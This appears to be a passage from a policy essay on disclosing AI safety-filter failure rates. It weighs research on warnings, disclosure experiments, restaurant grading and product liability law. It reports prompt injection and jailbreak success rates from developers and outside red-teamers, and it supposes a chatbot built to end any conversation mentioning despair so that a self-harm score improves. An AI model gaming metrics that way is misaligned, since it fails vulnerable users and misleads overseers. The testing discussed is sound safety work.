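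Some messages backfire more directly. Green and Armstrong showed 317 people advertisements for two dentists, only one of whom had credentials in implant dentistry. People who also saw a disclaimer required by Florida were more likely to recommend the dentist without the credentials. Green and Armstrong oppose mandatory disclaimers and ran the experiment for a court case, so the result deserves some caution. But they accept that safety warnings usually help, and they cite another study that is directly relevant to vague caveats. Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala ran four experiments with 555 people and found that participants who already liked a product liked it more after learning something mildly negative about it. This happened when participants weren't thinking hard about the advertisement, and most people probably give the small print under a chat window just as little thought.

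### Experiments with AI warnings

Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that a warning about AI errors might change: whether users suspect an answer is wrong, whether they check it, and whether they rely on it. They conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but have the weakest and most mixed effects of those they reviewed. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, for example, medical students who saw the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning were no less likely to take its diagnostic advice than students who saw no warning. Spearing and colleagues found that a warning about AI as a source made people trust AI less in general, but did not reduce the influence of the specific false claims they then read.

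Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a somewhat more encouraging result. They recruited 400 people to answer two difficult reasoning questions from a law school admissions test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and answered again. The researchers arranged for the advice on the reasoning questions to be correct about half the time. A quarter of the participants saw a disclaimer beginning "Remember to verify this information" after every piece of advice. A second group saw advice that highlighted words the model had generated with low confidence, a third saw advice that only hinted at the answer, and the rest saw the advice alone.

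A good warning should help people reject bad advice without making them reject good advice. Bo and colleagues therefore looked at cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice, and divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed.

A ratio of 1 means people follow good and bad advice equally often. On the reasoning questions, people who saw no disclaimer followed 66% of the good advice and 56% of the bad, a ratio of 1.17. With the disclaimer, they followed 71% of the good and 44% of the bad, a ratio of 1.62. In the jar task, the disclaimer made no statistically significant difference to the ratio.

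The improvement on the reasoning questions had a p-value of 0.04, so a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the disclaimer did nothing. That is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers made twelve comparisons of this ratio, across three interventions and several ways of scoring the jar task. Twelve independent comparisons with no real effects would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 46% of the time, though that figure is only approximate here because these comparisons overlap. But the ratio was higher with the disclaimer in all four of its comparisons, as we would expect if it helped a little.

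The disclaimer did not significantly improve the accuracy of people's final answers in either task. One reason may be that rejecting bad advice does not help participants whose own answer was also wrong, and they answered only 36% of the reasoning questions correctly on their own.

In the same experiment, the disclaimer changed behaviour on the reasoning questions, while participants who saw it rated the advice as less helpful but not significantly less accurate. These results don't support Blanchard and colleagues' description of the experiment as the most direct evidence to date that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. Their review is right, though, that the interventions generally failed to help people separate good advice from bad, since only the disclaimer did, and on only one task.

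The conditions were also unusually good for a warning. Participants had already thought about each question, could earn a bonus for correct answers, and saw the disclaimer only four times. Bo and colleagues caution that the effect may not last once people get used to the message.

The flattery experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues tested something users would find harder to check. Participants spent eight turns discussing a real dispute with a chatbot that sided with them. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any measure. Two longer banners warned about flattery, and one added that it can harm relationships and well-being. These lowered trust and perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who saw a warning would be less trusting than a randomly chosen person who saw no banner about 53% to 55% of the time, compared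 with 50% if the warning had no effect.

Participants who saw the flattery warnings were also slightly less sure that they had been in the right, by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show that the true effect is zero, because the margins of error extend to about 0.20, past the 0.15 that the researchers had chosen before collecting data as the smallest effect worth caring about. It also doesn't clearly establish that warnings affect trust more than they affect people's judgement of themselves. Only the 0.11 drop in trust was statistically significant, but it was nearly the same size as the 0.09 drop in how sure people were that they had been right. The safest reading is that the warnings did little to either. Their estimated effect on willingness to make amends was even closer to zero.

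Warnings may work especially poorly against flattery. In *Forewarned and forearmed*, Wood and Quinn (2003) combined the results of earlier experiments in which people were told that someone was about to try to persuade them. They explain that such a warning may lead people to resist if it makes them want to protect their existing views, though other motives, such as wanting to seem open-minded, can lead them to give ground instead. A flattering chatbot agrees with the user's existing view, so wanting to protect that view gives the user a reason to accept the flattery.

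There is less evidence that a disclaimer can make people trust an AI system more. An exploratory study of 52 people suggested this, but moving the disclaimer had no statistically significant effect. With so few participants, the result needs further testing before anyone relies on it.

### Telling users when a system is likely to be wrong

More specific information seems to work better than a general caveat. In a 2023 study, Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of the situations in which an AI system tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues report that this helped people catch errors and rely on the system more appropriately in all three areas tested. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) changed a model's explanations so that the confidence they expressed matched the model's internal estimates. This narrowed the gap between how accurate users thought the model was and how accurate it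 was.

Martel and Rand (2024), in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, conclude that labels on social media posts that fact-checkers have judged inaccurate reduce belief in those posts and sharing of them. These labels show readers which claim to doubt.

An AI company can't easily give users the same help with filter failures. To label a harmful reply, it would first have to detect it, and then it could usually block it instead. Labels might still be useful for borderline replies that the company doesn't want to block. But most failures in a residual failure rate are ones the company didn't recognise at the time, so it can tell users the rate but can't warn them about a failure as it happens.

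Even a correct accuracy figure can give users the wrong expectation. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and had some of them use one of three AI models, all now several generations old. Tested alone, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the models did so less than 34.5% of the time and performed no better than people who used their normal sources. If a clinic had used the first figure to tell patients its chatbot was "95% accurate", patients who relied on it would have been badly misled about their own chances of identifying a relevant condition.

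Users may also learn little from a number they can't compare with anything. Since 2006, US food labels have had to list grams of trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. Robinson and colleagues argue that few shoppers know how many grams is a lot, so most treat the number as a plain warning that something bad is present. (Americans did eat about 78% less trans fat by 2012 than in 2003, but manufacturers changing their recipes may explain much of the fall.) Most people would probably treat a 0.5% filter failure rate in much the same way, except that it might reassure them because it sounds low.

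### Errors users can check and failures they can't prevent

Most of these AI experiments are about wrong answers, which users can often do something about. Someone who doubts a quotation, for example, can look it up. Checking takes time but usually reveals whether the answer is wrong, so a warning only has to remind people to check. Even so, the warnings in these experiments had small and inconsistent effects.

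Filter failures differ in what a user can do about them. When a filter lets through dangerous advice about combining two medicines, the user can check with a pharmacist, as with any other factual claim. In a prompt injection attack, the user probably won't see the hidden instruction, but can still keep the AI agent away from a bank account or require it to ask before making payments. These precautions are specific, and a published attack success rate gives people a reason to take them. But they also make the agent less useful, and the research on inconvenience suggests that many people won't bother.

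A warning is harder to act on when the user is thinking about suicide. Suppose the filter fails in 1 of every 200 such conversations, and the company tells every user so. Users can't tell from the number whether theirs is the conversation where it fails. They could distrust every conversation, but that would mean 199 false alarms for every real failure, and people soon stop responding to alarms that are usually false. They also have no quotation to look up. They would have to judge whether a sympathetic-sounding reply was making things worse, and a crisis impairs that kind of judgement.

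The other stages are just as likely to fail. Someone in despair may ignore a banner, and may believe a harmful reply because it agrees with how they already feel, much as people in the flattery experiment kept believing they were right. A warning can even have the opposite effect on motivation, because a published failure rate gives a user who wants the harmful answer a reason to keep trying.

Andrews describes two beliefs that help people act on a frightening message: that the recommended precaution works, and that they can carry it out. A failure rate on its own recommends no precaution, so it can't give a frightened user either belief. A crisis line's phone number could, but a company can display one without disclosing how often its filter fails.

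Users can avoid this risk by not using the chatbot. That choice is most realistic when someone makes it calmly and in advance, such as a parent deciding whether a teenager should have an account. A failure rate could help with that decision. But when a crisis comes, the person at risk may never have seen the rate and may not be with the person who did.

Evidence about warnings on factual errors therefore can't settle what disclosing a filter's failure rate would do. If anything, disclosure should affect behaviour during a conversation less than those warnings do, because there is less for users to do. It could have a larger effect on how people choose a product or supervise a child, but the experiments above didn't measure those decisions. None of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate gave ordinary users a safety filter's failure rate and observed what they did next.

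Researchers could run some of the missing experiments fairly easily. They could offer people two chatbots with different failure rates and see whether the figures affect their choice, or tell some parents how much worse a filter performs in long conversations and see whether those parents set time limits. They could also test whether a low number makes people less careful than no number at all. Studying people in crisis would be much harder, since no ethics board should allow researchers to expose suicidal people to a filter that sometimes fails to find out whether a warning protects them. Evidence about that group will probably have to come from records of real conversations, which the companies hold.

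## How disclosure changes the company that makes it

If most users can do little with a failure rate, publishing it may matter more for its effect on the company. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, note that when health and safety disclosures help, they usually do so by changing the discloser's behaviour rather than the audience's. A company that has to publish an embarrassing number may work to lower it. But its managers may decide they no longer need to fix a risk they have admitted.

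### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Much of the evidence that disclosure can make people behave worse comes from experiments on conflicts of interest, in which an adviser profits from giving bad advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had 147 students play a game with six jars of coins. Some students saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, then guessed its value, and could earn up to $5 for an accurate guess. The others were advisers, who examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to a guesser.

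One group of advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. The rest earned more when it was too high, with a maximum of $5.50 when it was more than $5 too high. For some of these conflicted advisers, the guesser saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid. The table shows the results, which Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports in full.

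| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Gap between advice and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Error in the guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00, but guessers moved only about $2.50 further away from it, and even that change could have been due to chance. Disclosure was meant to protect the guessers, but their errors grew by 30%.

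One flaw in this experiment is that students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the right answer. A second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of houses in Pittsburgh, largely avoided that problem. Conflicted advisers exaggerated by about $31,000 when they didn't disclose their pay and by about $52,000 when they had to. This time the guessers clearly discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but not by enough, and they earned 87 cents per house with disclosure compared with $1.37 without it.

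Cain and colleagues suggest two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they hear (strategic exaggeration), or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned (moral licensing). Later experiments gave mixed support for strategic exaggeration, since some advisers became more restrained after disclosing. The evidence for moral licensing was stronger, because participants judged it less unethical to mislead people with biased advice if a disclosure came first.

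Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener, as Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure*. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice games, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers won a prize only if the chooser picked the worse game. When these advisers recommended it without revealing their interest, 52% of choosers followed the advice. When they revealed their interest, 81% did, even though choosers trusted the advice less. Disclosure made the advice awkward to refuse, because refusing might look like an accusation or an unwillingness to do the adviser a favour. The pressure eased when choosers could decide in private or had time to think.

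Other researchers have not found these effects. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, advisers deceived people equally often with and without disclosure, and did not consider deception more acceptable after disclosing. Robertson (2010) found in *Biased Advice* that requiring disclosure improved people's decisions when they could also consult an unbiased adviser. Disclosure has also reduced bias in experiments where listeners could punish advisers or learn their reputations.

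Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these more favourable experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. A biased doctor can usually believe, or at least plausibly claim, that the recommended drug was a good choice. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but the objection seems right. It suggests that disclosure should do the most good where outsiders can tell that the discloser has behaved badly and can penalise it.

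Unlike the student advisers, who disclosed a motive, a company that publishes its filter's failure rate discloses how well a product performs. Strategic exaggeration has no close equivalent here, because a company gains nothing by weakening its filter to offset users' caution, although it might advertise more boldly. The social pressure probably doesn't carry over either. Patients may worry about insulting their doctor, but few people keep using an app because they're afraid of offending the company that made it.

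Moral licensing seems more likely to carry over from the laboratory to companies. An employee who would otherwise argue for delaying a launch may feel less obliged to do so if users have been told the filter's failure rate. Cain reviews experiments in which groups cooperated less than individuals and made stingier offers in bargaining games, and argues that disclosure's problems could be at least as bad in organisations as in individuals. But unlike laboratory participants, companies have safety staff, lawyers and long-term reputations to protect. None of these experiments measured whether a company spent less on safety after admitting a flaw.

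Cain and Banker also raise a simpler concern that relying on disclosure may replace efforts to fix the underlying problem, which they think may be the most consequential concern. A company could make this choice just by comparing the cost of a fix with the cost of a warning, without anyone feeling licensed to behave badly.

### Warning instead of fixing

For a company that cares only about its legal costs, a fix pays if

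cost of the fix < share of harm removed × number of harms × chance of liability × damages per harm.

Suppose a filter's failures will cause 100 harms of $1 million each, and a fix costing $20 million would prevent half of them. If the company has a 60% chance of being liable for each harm, the fix saves it

0.5 × 100 × 0.6 × $1 million = $30 million,

so the company makes the fix. Now suppose that publishing the failure rate cuts the chance of liability to 30%, because courts accept that users knew the risk. The fix then saves only $15 million, and the company is better off leaving the filter alone. The fix would still have prevented $50 million of harm for $20 million. In this example, any disclosure that brings the chance of liability below 40% stops a fix that was well worth making.

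The result is different if the disclosure itself prevents harm. If users who learn the failure rate take precautions that avoid 70 of the 100 harms, the fix would prevent only 15 of the remaining 30. It would cost $20 million to avoid $15 million of harm, which is a poor use of money, whoever pays. The company's decision not to fix the filter is then reasonable, because users have taken over part of the work of preventing harm. If users can't act on the failure rate, all 100 harms still happen, but the company pays for fewer of them.

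Publishing a failure rate could lower the chance of liability, depending on the law, but it could also raise that chance by showing that the company knew of the danger. The formula also leaves out harms too large for the company to pay for. If a failed biology filter contributed to a catastrophe, the damages could exceed everything the company owns, so the threat of liability would be too weak an incentive even without a disclosure.

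Lost customers can reverse the calculation. The fix now pays if

cost of the fix < liability saved + profit from customers the fix would keep.

If the chance of liability is 30%, the fix saves the company $15 million, so it needs another $5 million to justify the fix. At $50 of profit per subscriber per year, the fix would have to keep 100,000 subscribers for a year. It would have to keep more than 300,000 to give the company a stronger reason to fix the filter than it had before disclosure, because the profit from those subscribers must first replace the $15 million that disclosure took away.

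Customers are most likely to react this strongly when they bear the risk themselves and can compare the company with a competitor. A business choosing an AI agent to handle confidential files meets both conditions if several developers publish comparable attack rates. A weak biology filter gives someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals little reason to switch, since strangers would suffer most if it failed. Some customers may prefer a weaker filter. If the fix blocks so many harmless requests that 100,000 subscribers leave, the company loses another $5 million.

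### Restaurants that had to post a grade

Los Angeles County is the most famous example of disclosure apparently making companies improve. In November 1997, a television report used hidden cameras to show dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county passed an ordinance on displaying hygiene grades, and in January 1998 its inspectors began issuing grade cards for restaurant windows.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, estimated that hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more revenue than those with a B. For a restaurant with revenue of $400,000 a year, close to the county's average, that difference is $20,000, enough to pay for a lot of cleaning. They also estimated that the cards reduced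 hospitalisations for foodborne illness by 20%.

Scores might have risen only because inspectors, knowing that a B would drive away a restaurant's customers, became more generous. The hospital result mattered because, if fewer people were getting sick, kitchens had presumably become cleaner.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found a serious problem with this evidence. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the cards appeared, so hospitalisations there were already falling from an unusually high level. When they applied the original method to the other counties of Southern California, they found nearly the same apparent effect, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy. After they accounted for the outbreak, they found no evidence that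 the cards had reduced illness.

Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a reply. They agreed that hospitalisations in Los Angeles had not fallen significantly more than in the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that this was implausible because the benefit would have had to spread across ten counties almost immediately, while inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles. The outbreak's main source appeared to be one large egg ranch, and reforms to egg production offered a better explanation for the regional decline.

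Handan-Nader and Ho make the stronger argument. Nobody in this exchange overturned the findings on scores and revenue, so it still seems likely that the cards gave restaurants a financial reason to get better grades. But without the hospital result, it is harder to know how much of the improvement came from cleaner kitchens and how much from softer grading. Some evidence from New York City is more encouraging. Salmonella infections there fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after letter grades began, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health's *Letter Grade Program Linked to Declines in Salmonella Infections*. The researcher who found this cautions that it shows only an association.

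The same question is more acute for an AI company's published failure rate, because AI companies often design the test, run it and grade the answers themselves, while government inspectors checked Los Angeles restaurants. If a lower rate brings in customers, the company has a reason to improve its filter, but also to choose an easier test.

### Do AI companies compete on attack rates?

Competition over failure rates is most plausible for prompt injection, because the businesses that buy AI agents are often the ones harmed by the attacks. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared what three developers disclosed. Anthropic published attack success rates for different uses of its model, with and without safeguards. OpenAI gave benchmark scores, and Google reported only improvements relative to its earlier models. VentureBeat advised buyers to ask every vendor for rates like Anthropic's and wrote that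 procurement teams were beginning to do so.

Disclosure and performance have both changed since then. By August, OpenAI had added prompt injection results to its report on GPT-5.6, including the unflattering finding that attacks succeeded more often through tools and outside content than through direct chat, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, the success rate per attempt fell from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports. Opus models are larger than Sonnet models, so this isn't purely a change over time. A low rate also brings good publicity. When no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5, The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

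This looks like competition, but publishing the rates may not have caused the improvement, because companies that want to sell agents have to make them safe enough to use whether or not anyone publishes a score. Researchers could get closer to an answer by checking whether attack rates fall faster on tests with public results than on similar tests with private results.

Buyers also find it hard to reward the best product because companies publish different measures. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a robustness score, where higher is better, on attacks it already knew about. Anthropic reported attack success, where lower is better, and had dropped its measure of direct prompt injection. VentureBeat thought Anthropic's reason was sound, since indirect attacks matter more to businesses, but noted that the change made results harder to compare from year to year.

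Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is closer to a hygiene grade. The security firm runs its own tests on models from many developers, publishes every result and keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. In November 2026, attempts to get help with chemical weapons got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time. Buyers can compare these rates directly, but developers don't have to display them where people sign up, and a buyer who isn't worried about chemical weapons has little financial reason to care.

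### When a published rate becomes evidence

If a published failure rate can help an injured person sue, companies may measure less. Lawyers might advise engineers not to run a test whose result could later appear in court. This chilling effect can occur even when testing would prevent a great deal of harm.

The company in the earlier example faces 100 harms of $1 million each. If it does no testing and has a 30% chance of liability for each harm, it expects to pay $30 million. Suppose a $1 million test would reveal a weakness that costs $5 million to fix, and the fix would prevent 40 harms. If the chance of liability stays at 30%, the company's expected total cost falls to $24 million, made up of $6 million for the test and the fix and $18 million for the remaining 60 harms. But if publishing the result raises the chance of liability for those 60 harms to 60%, the total rises to $42 million.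 A company that cared only about money would then not run the test, and 40 people would suffer harms that the fix would have prevented.

In the earlier example, publication lowered the company's liability and gave it less reason to fix the filter. Here, the company has less reason to look for problems because publishing them raises its liability. A court could avoid both effects by not counting disclosure for or against the company, but that may be difficult when the failure rate is also some of the best evidence of what the company knew.

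There is little direct evidence of how strong this chilling effect is. Cain found that people who would have to disclose a conflict sometimes avoided the technical conditions that triggered the requirement, even when doing so left them worse off. A company might similarly keep a test informal, or define "failure" so narrowly that few cases count. It would have difficulty stopping all testing, because engineers need to know what gets past a filter to improve it. Large AI companies have also kept publishing attack rates while facing lawsuits. The chilling effect may therefore mainly affect which tests companies choose and how vaguely they report the results, and outsiders would have trouble detecting either.

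One proposed answer is a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from some legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. A narrow version would stop injured people from using a published failure rate as evidence. This would make publishing less risky, but it could keep out evidence that someone needs to win a deserved case. A broader version would reduce the liability of any company that tests its filter and publishes the result. That could bring back the first problem. If the safe harbour cuts the chance of liability from 60% to 30%, the company no longer makes the $20 million fix. Lawmakers could protect only companies that also repair the weaknesses they find, but a regulator or court would have to decide which repairs were good enough.

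Lawmakers could instead make reporting compulsory, so that no company gains by staying quiet. Voluntary systems can leave large gaps. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that when Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to take part in hygiene grading, only 58% of inspections led to a grade posted online. Los Angeles restaurants improved almost as much where posting was voluntary as where it was compulsory, but Jin and Leslie warn that the restaurants in voluntary areas may have expected posting to become compulsory.

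Compulsory reporting also has drawbacks. A regulator has to specify the test, since otherwise each company can choose one on which its filter scores well, and a fixed test becomes less informative as attackers find new methods. The expense would be hardest on small developers. Companies might also improve their scores in harmful ways. Ho and colleagues cite research which concluded that report cards for heart surgery made society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients. A hospital can improve its record by turning away the sickest people, and an AI company could improve its self-harm score by having the chatbot end any conversation in which a user mentions despair.

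Disclosure may discourage a company from measuring its filter's failures. Outside testing avoids part of this problem, because the company can't suppress a result by declining to run the test. Gray Swan can attack any model it can access. But it can't see ordinary conversations, where a company worried about lawsuits could quietly stop counting the harmful requests that get through.

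## When a warning is enough under product liability law

In the earlier examples, publishing a failure rate either halved a company's chance of being liable for a harm or doubled it. American product liability law allows both results because an injured person can bring two claims about the same product. A good warning usually defeats a claim for failure to warn, but it often doesn't defeat a claim of design defect and may even help prove one.

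### Two claims about one product

State courts make most of this law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises it in Restatements, which are not binding until a court or legislature adopts them. Under the third Restatement, someone claiming failure to warn must show that the product was not reasonably safe without a better warning, and someone claiming a design defect must show that it was not reasonably safe without a reasonable alternative design. In *Risk-Utility Analysis in the Failure to Warn Context*, Rheingold and Feinglass (1997) call the definition of failure to warn well accepted, but say it is highly controversial to require injured people to prove that a better design was possible.

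A label on a ladder that reads "Do not step on the fourth rung" might fully defeat a claim that the maker failed to warn the buyer about a weak rung. A jury could still decide that the maker should have replaced the rung.

Product law also recognises manufacturing defects, where a single item departs from its design. A company that says one in 500 of its ladders has a weak rung is describing manufacturing defects, for which care is no defence. If a filter misses one harmful chat in 500, the misses are probably a question of design, because every customer gets the same filter. After a fatal Tesla crash, the plaintiffs argued that mistakes in AI software might count as manufacturing defects. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) rejected the claim because nothing suggested that the car's software differed from what Tesla had intended. Someone injured by a filter's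 failure will therefore usually have to show that the company should have built the filter differently or said something different about it.

Florida courts test a design in two ways, and a failure rate matters differently in each. Under the consumer-expectations test, courts consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Disclosing the failure rate honestly and prominently could help the company, because people who know that a filter misses 2% of harmful requests expect some misses, unless the company's advertising promises something better. Under the risk-utility test, courts consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and the 2% figure mostly helps to measure how large that danger was.

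### An exploding tyre

In the Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the facts about the warning strongly favoured the manufacturer, Goodrich. Roberto Martinez was inflating a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim when it exploded and injured him. A label on the tyre warned that this combination could kill and showed an explosion throwing a worker into the air. It also warned people not to lean over the tyre while inflating it, but Martinez was leaning over it. He and his family argued that Goodrich should have made a tyre that wouldn't explode, and didn't claim that the warning was inadequate.

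A ring of steel wire called the bead holds a tyre to its rim. Goodrich's bead had a splice, and a rival company had reported in 1955 that beads of this kind tended to break near the splice. The technology for a stronger, spliceless bead was widely available by 1975, and three competitors were using it in some of their tyres by 1982. Goodrich began using it in 1991, a year after making the tyre that injured Martinez. One of Goodrich's experts testified that on the wrong rim the old bead might break at 60 pounds per square inch, while the new one would hold until at least 130.

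The jury held Goodrich entirely responsible and found that Martinez had not been negligent, although he had ignored a warning that pictured the kind of accident he had. He had just taken a 16-inch tyre off the same rim, so he assumed that the rim was 16 inches too. He knew what to avoid but didn't realise that he was doing it. A chatbot user who has read that the filter sometimes fails is in much the same position when it fails during a conversation.

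The court upheld the compensation by five votes to four. The dissenting justices thought that a clear warning, which Martinez could have followed, made the tyre reasonably safe as a matter of law. They had some evidence that the label worked. Few people had reported accidents with tyres that carried it, and Goodrich said that 33 of the 34 earlier lawsuits over mismatched tyres involved labels without the picture. It's hard to say how much the picture helped without knowing how many tyres carried each label. The majority agreed that the accident record was relevant and might persuade many juries, but decided that a jury should weigh it against the evidence of a better design.

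The injured person has to show that the alternative's foreseeable safety benefits outweigh its disadvantages, including any added expense, loss of usefulness or new dangers, so the majority's rule does not require a company to always sell the safest possible product. Goodrich argued that a mismatched tyre with the stronger bead would fail later, on the road. That would have been a good defence if true, but a Goodrich expert with 25 years in the industry had never heard of anyone being hurt that way. The Texas Supreme Court later confirmed that a maker is liable for a design only if a safer alternative exists and the product's risks outweigh its utility.

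AI companies have a more plausible version of Goodrich's argument, because stricter filters also turn away legitimate users. A court that applied the Texas rule would have to count those losses against the stricter filter.

### Can a seller assume that people heed warnings?

Goodrich's main argument relied on comment j, a note to section 402A of the second Restatement, published in 1965. Under comment j, a seller who gives a warning may reasonably assume that people will read and heed it, and a product that is safe if they do is not defective. The Texas court rejected comment j in favor of comment l, a note to section 2 of the third Restatement, which requires a safer design, where one is reasonable, instead of a warning that leaves "a significant residuum" of risk.

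Comment l's reasons match the research on warnings. Warnings may not reach all users, and the users they do reach may be inattentive or poorly motivated to follow them. The third Restatement gives the example of a worker who jumps onto the back step of a moving garbage truck, loses his balance and gets his foot caught in the machinery. Large red letters on the truck warn people to keep their hands and feet away. Even if he had read and believed the warning, he could not have obeyed it while falling, so he can still argue that the truck needed a guard.

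But comment l also protects companies when no reasonable alternative design would avoid the risk, because adequate warnings will then normally make the product reasonably safe. A company's legal position therefore depends heavily on whether it could have built a better filter at a reasonable cost, and much less on whether its filter is perfect.

Some courts still give warnings more weight. In *Remove Child Before Washing*, Moore and Lewis (2021) discuss *Hickerson v. Yamaha*, in which a federal appeals court applying South Carolina law ruled for a jet ski maker. The court concluded that an adequate warning defeats a claim of defective design, partly because South Carolina's legislature had adopted the notes to section 402A as a guide to the state's product law. Moore and Lewis object that the judges overlooked a later decision in which the state's highest court adopted the third Restatement's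 test for designs. Their objection seems sound, but an AI company sued in South Carolina would still cite *Hickerson*.

Even comment j to Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts might not help a company that publishes only a failure rate. The comment protects a product that is safe if people follow its warning, and a failure rate alone gives people no instructions to follow.

Moore and Lewis describe a similar order of preference among engineers, who first try to design a hazard out of a product. If that would make the product useless, they guard against the hazard, and they rely on a warning only for what remains. A circular saw needs a sharp blade, so its maker covers most of the blade with a guard and warns people about the exposed part. For a chatbot, designing out the hazard might mean training a model that doesn't know how to make a pathogen more dangerous. A separate safety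 filter is a guard, and publishing its failure rate is a warning that it sometimes fails. The warning is useful, but it doesn't show that the company reduced those failures as much as it reasonably could.

### What an adequate warning contains

Carole MacDonald was 26 when she started taking a contraceptive pill made by Ortho. The dispenser carried a warning that the most serious known side effect was abnormal blood clotting, which could be fatal, and a booklet mentioned clots in vital organs such as the brain. About three years later, a clot in her brain destroyed about a fifth of its tissue. She testified that she hadn't known clotting could cause a stroke and wouldn't have taken the pill if she had.

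In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1985), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts reinstated a jury's verdict for MacDonald. It required Ortho to give users reasonable notice of the nature, gravity and likelihood of side effects that it knew or could have known about. An average user has to be able to understand the warning, and its tone has to suit the danger. The jury could reasonably have decided that leaving out the word "stroke" made the risk seem smaller or made it harder to understand. It could also have decided that a warning about death didn't cover permanent disability, which some people fear more. Ortho said it had complied with federal labelling rules, but the court treated compliance as evidence of care, not as a complete defence.

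The court didn't require a maker to express "likelihood" as a number, and a phrase such as "rarely" or "more often in long conversations" might be enough in some cases. The decision shows more clearly that a number isn't sufficient. Ortho's booklet discussed how much the pill increased the likelihood of hospitalisation or death from clotting, but the jury could still find the warning inadequate because it lacked the word "stroke". A chatbot company that discloses a 2% miss rate for self-harm conversations has given the likelihood of a miss, but it hasn't explained that a miss might be a reply that encourages someone to die.

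A very low rate doesn't necessarily remove the duty to warn. Rheingold and Feinglass cite a 1968 decision that the maker of a polio vaccine had to warn people about a one-in-a-million chance of catching polio from it. A company would probably have to warn about filter failures that can contribute to deaths, even if they occur in only one of every 227,000 chats.

Rheingold and Feinglass also report that courts have mostly refused to count the time and attention that longer labels demand of readers. Since printing another line costs almost nothing, a judge looking back at one injury will nearly always wish that the label had mentioned the danger. Rheingold, a trial lawyer who advised on the third Restatement, and Feinglass approve of this, and argue that makers can avoid confusion by putting the most important dangers first. But if courts penalise missing warnings and not excessive ones, companies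 have a reason to warn about everything, and the experiments on warnings suggest that people then ignore the warnings that matter.

A message can also be an instruction without being a warning. Tesla's cars displayed instructions to keep hands on the wheel and stay ready to take over. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled that these messages weren't necessarily adequate, because they didn't mention the danger of disobeying them. A chatbot's advice to "check important information" has the same weakness when the danger is physical injury.

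### Who has to receive the warning

A warning may be useless if it is in the wrong place. George McGee, the driver in the Tesla case, never looked at the owner's manual, which contained pages of warnings about Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system. Under Florida law, a user who didn't read a warning usually can't blame its wording for an injury. But an expert testified that the electronic manual was difficult to access, and the court let a jury decide whether Tesla was to blame for McGee's failure to read it. A company that puts its filter's failure rate on page 150 of a system card runs a similar risk if it later argues that users knew the rate.

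Makers can sometimes warn an expert intermediary instead of the user. A drug company ordinarily warns the prescribing doctor, who is supposed to weigh the risks for each patient. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts made an exception for contraceptive pills because healthy women actively chose them and usually saw a doctor about them only once a year. The dissenting judge objected that nearly every other court had applied the ordinary rule to contraceptives. The majority and the dissenting judge both accepted that a maker may rely on an intermediary who can be expected to pass on the warning or act on it.

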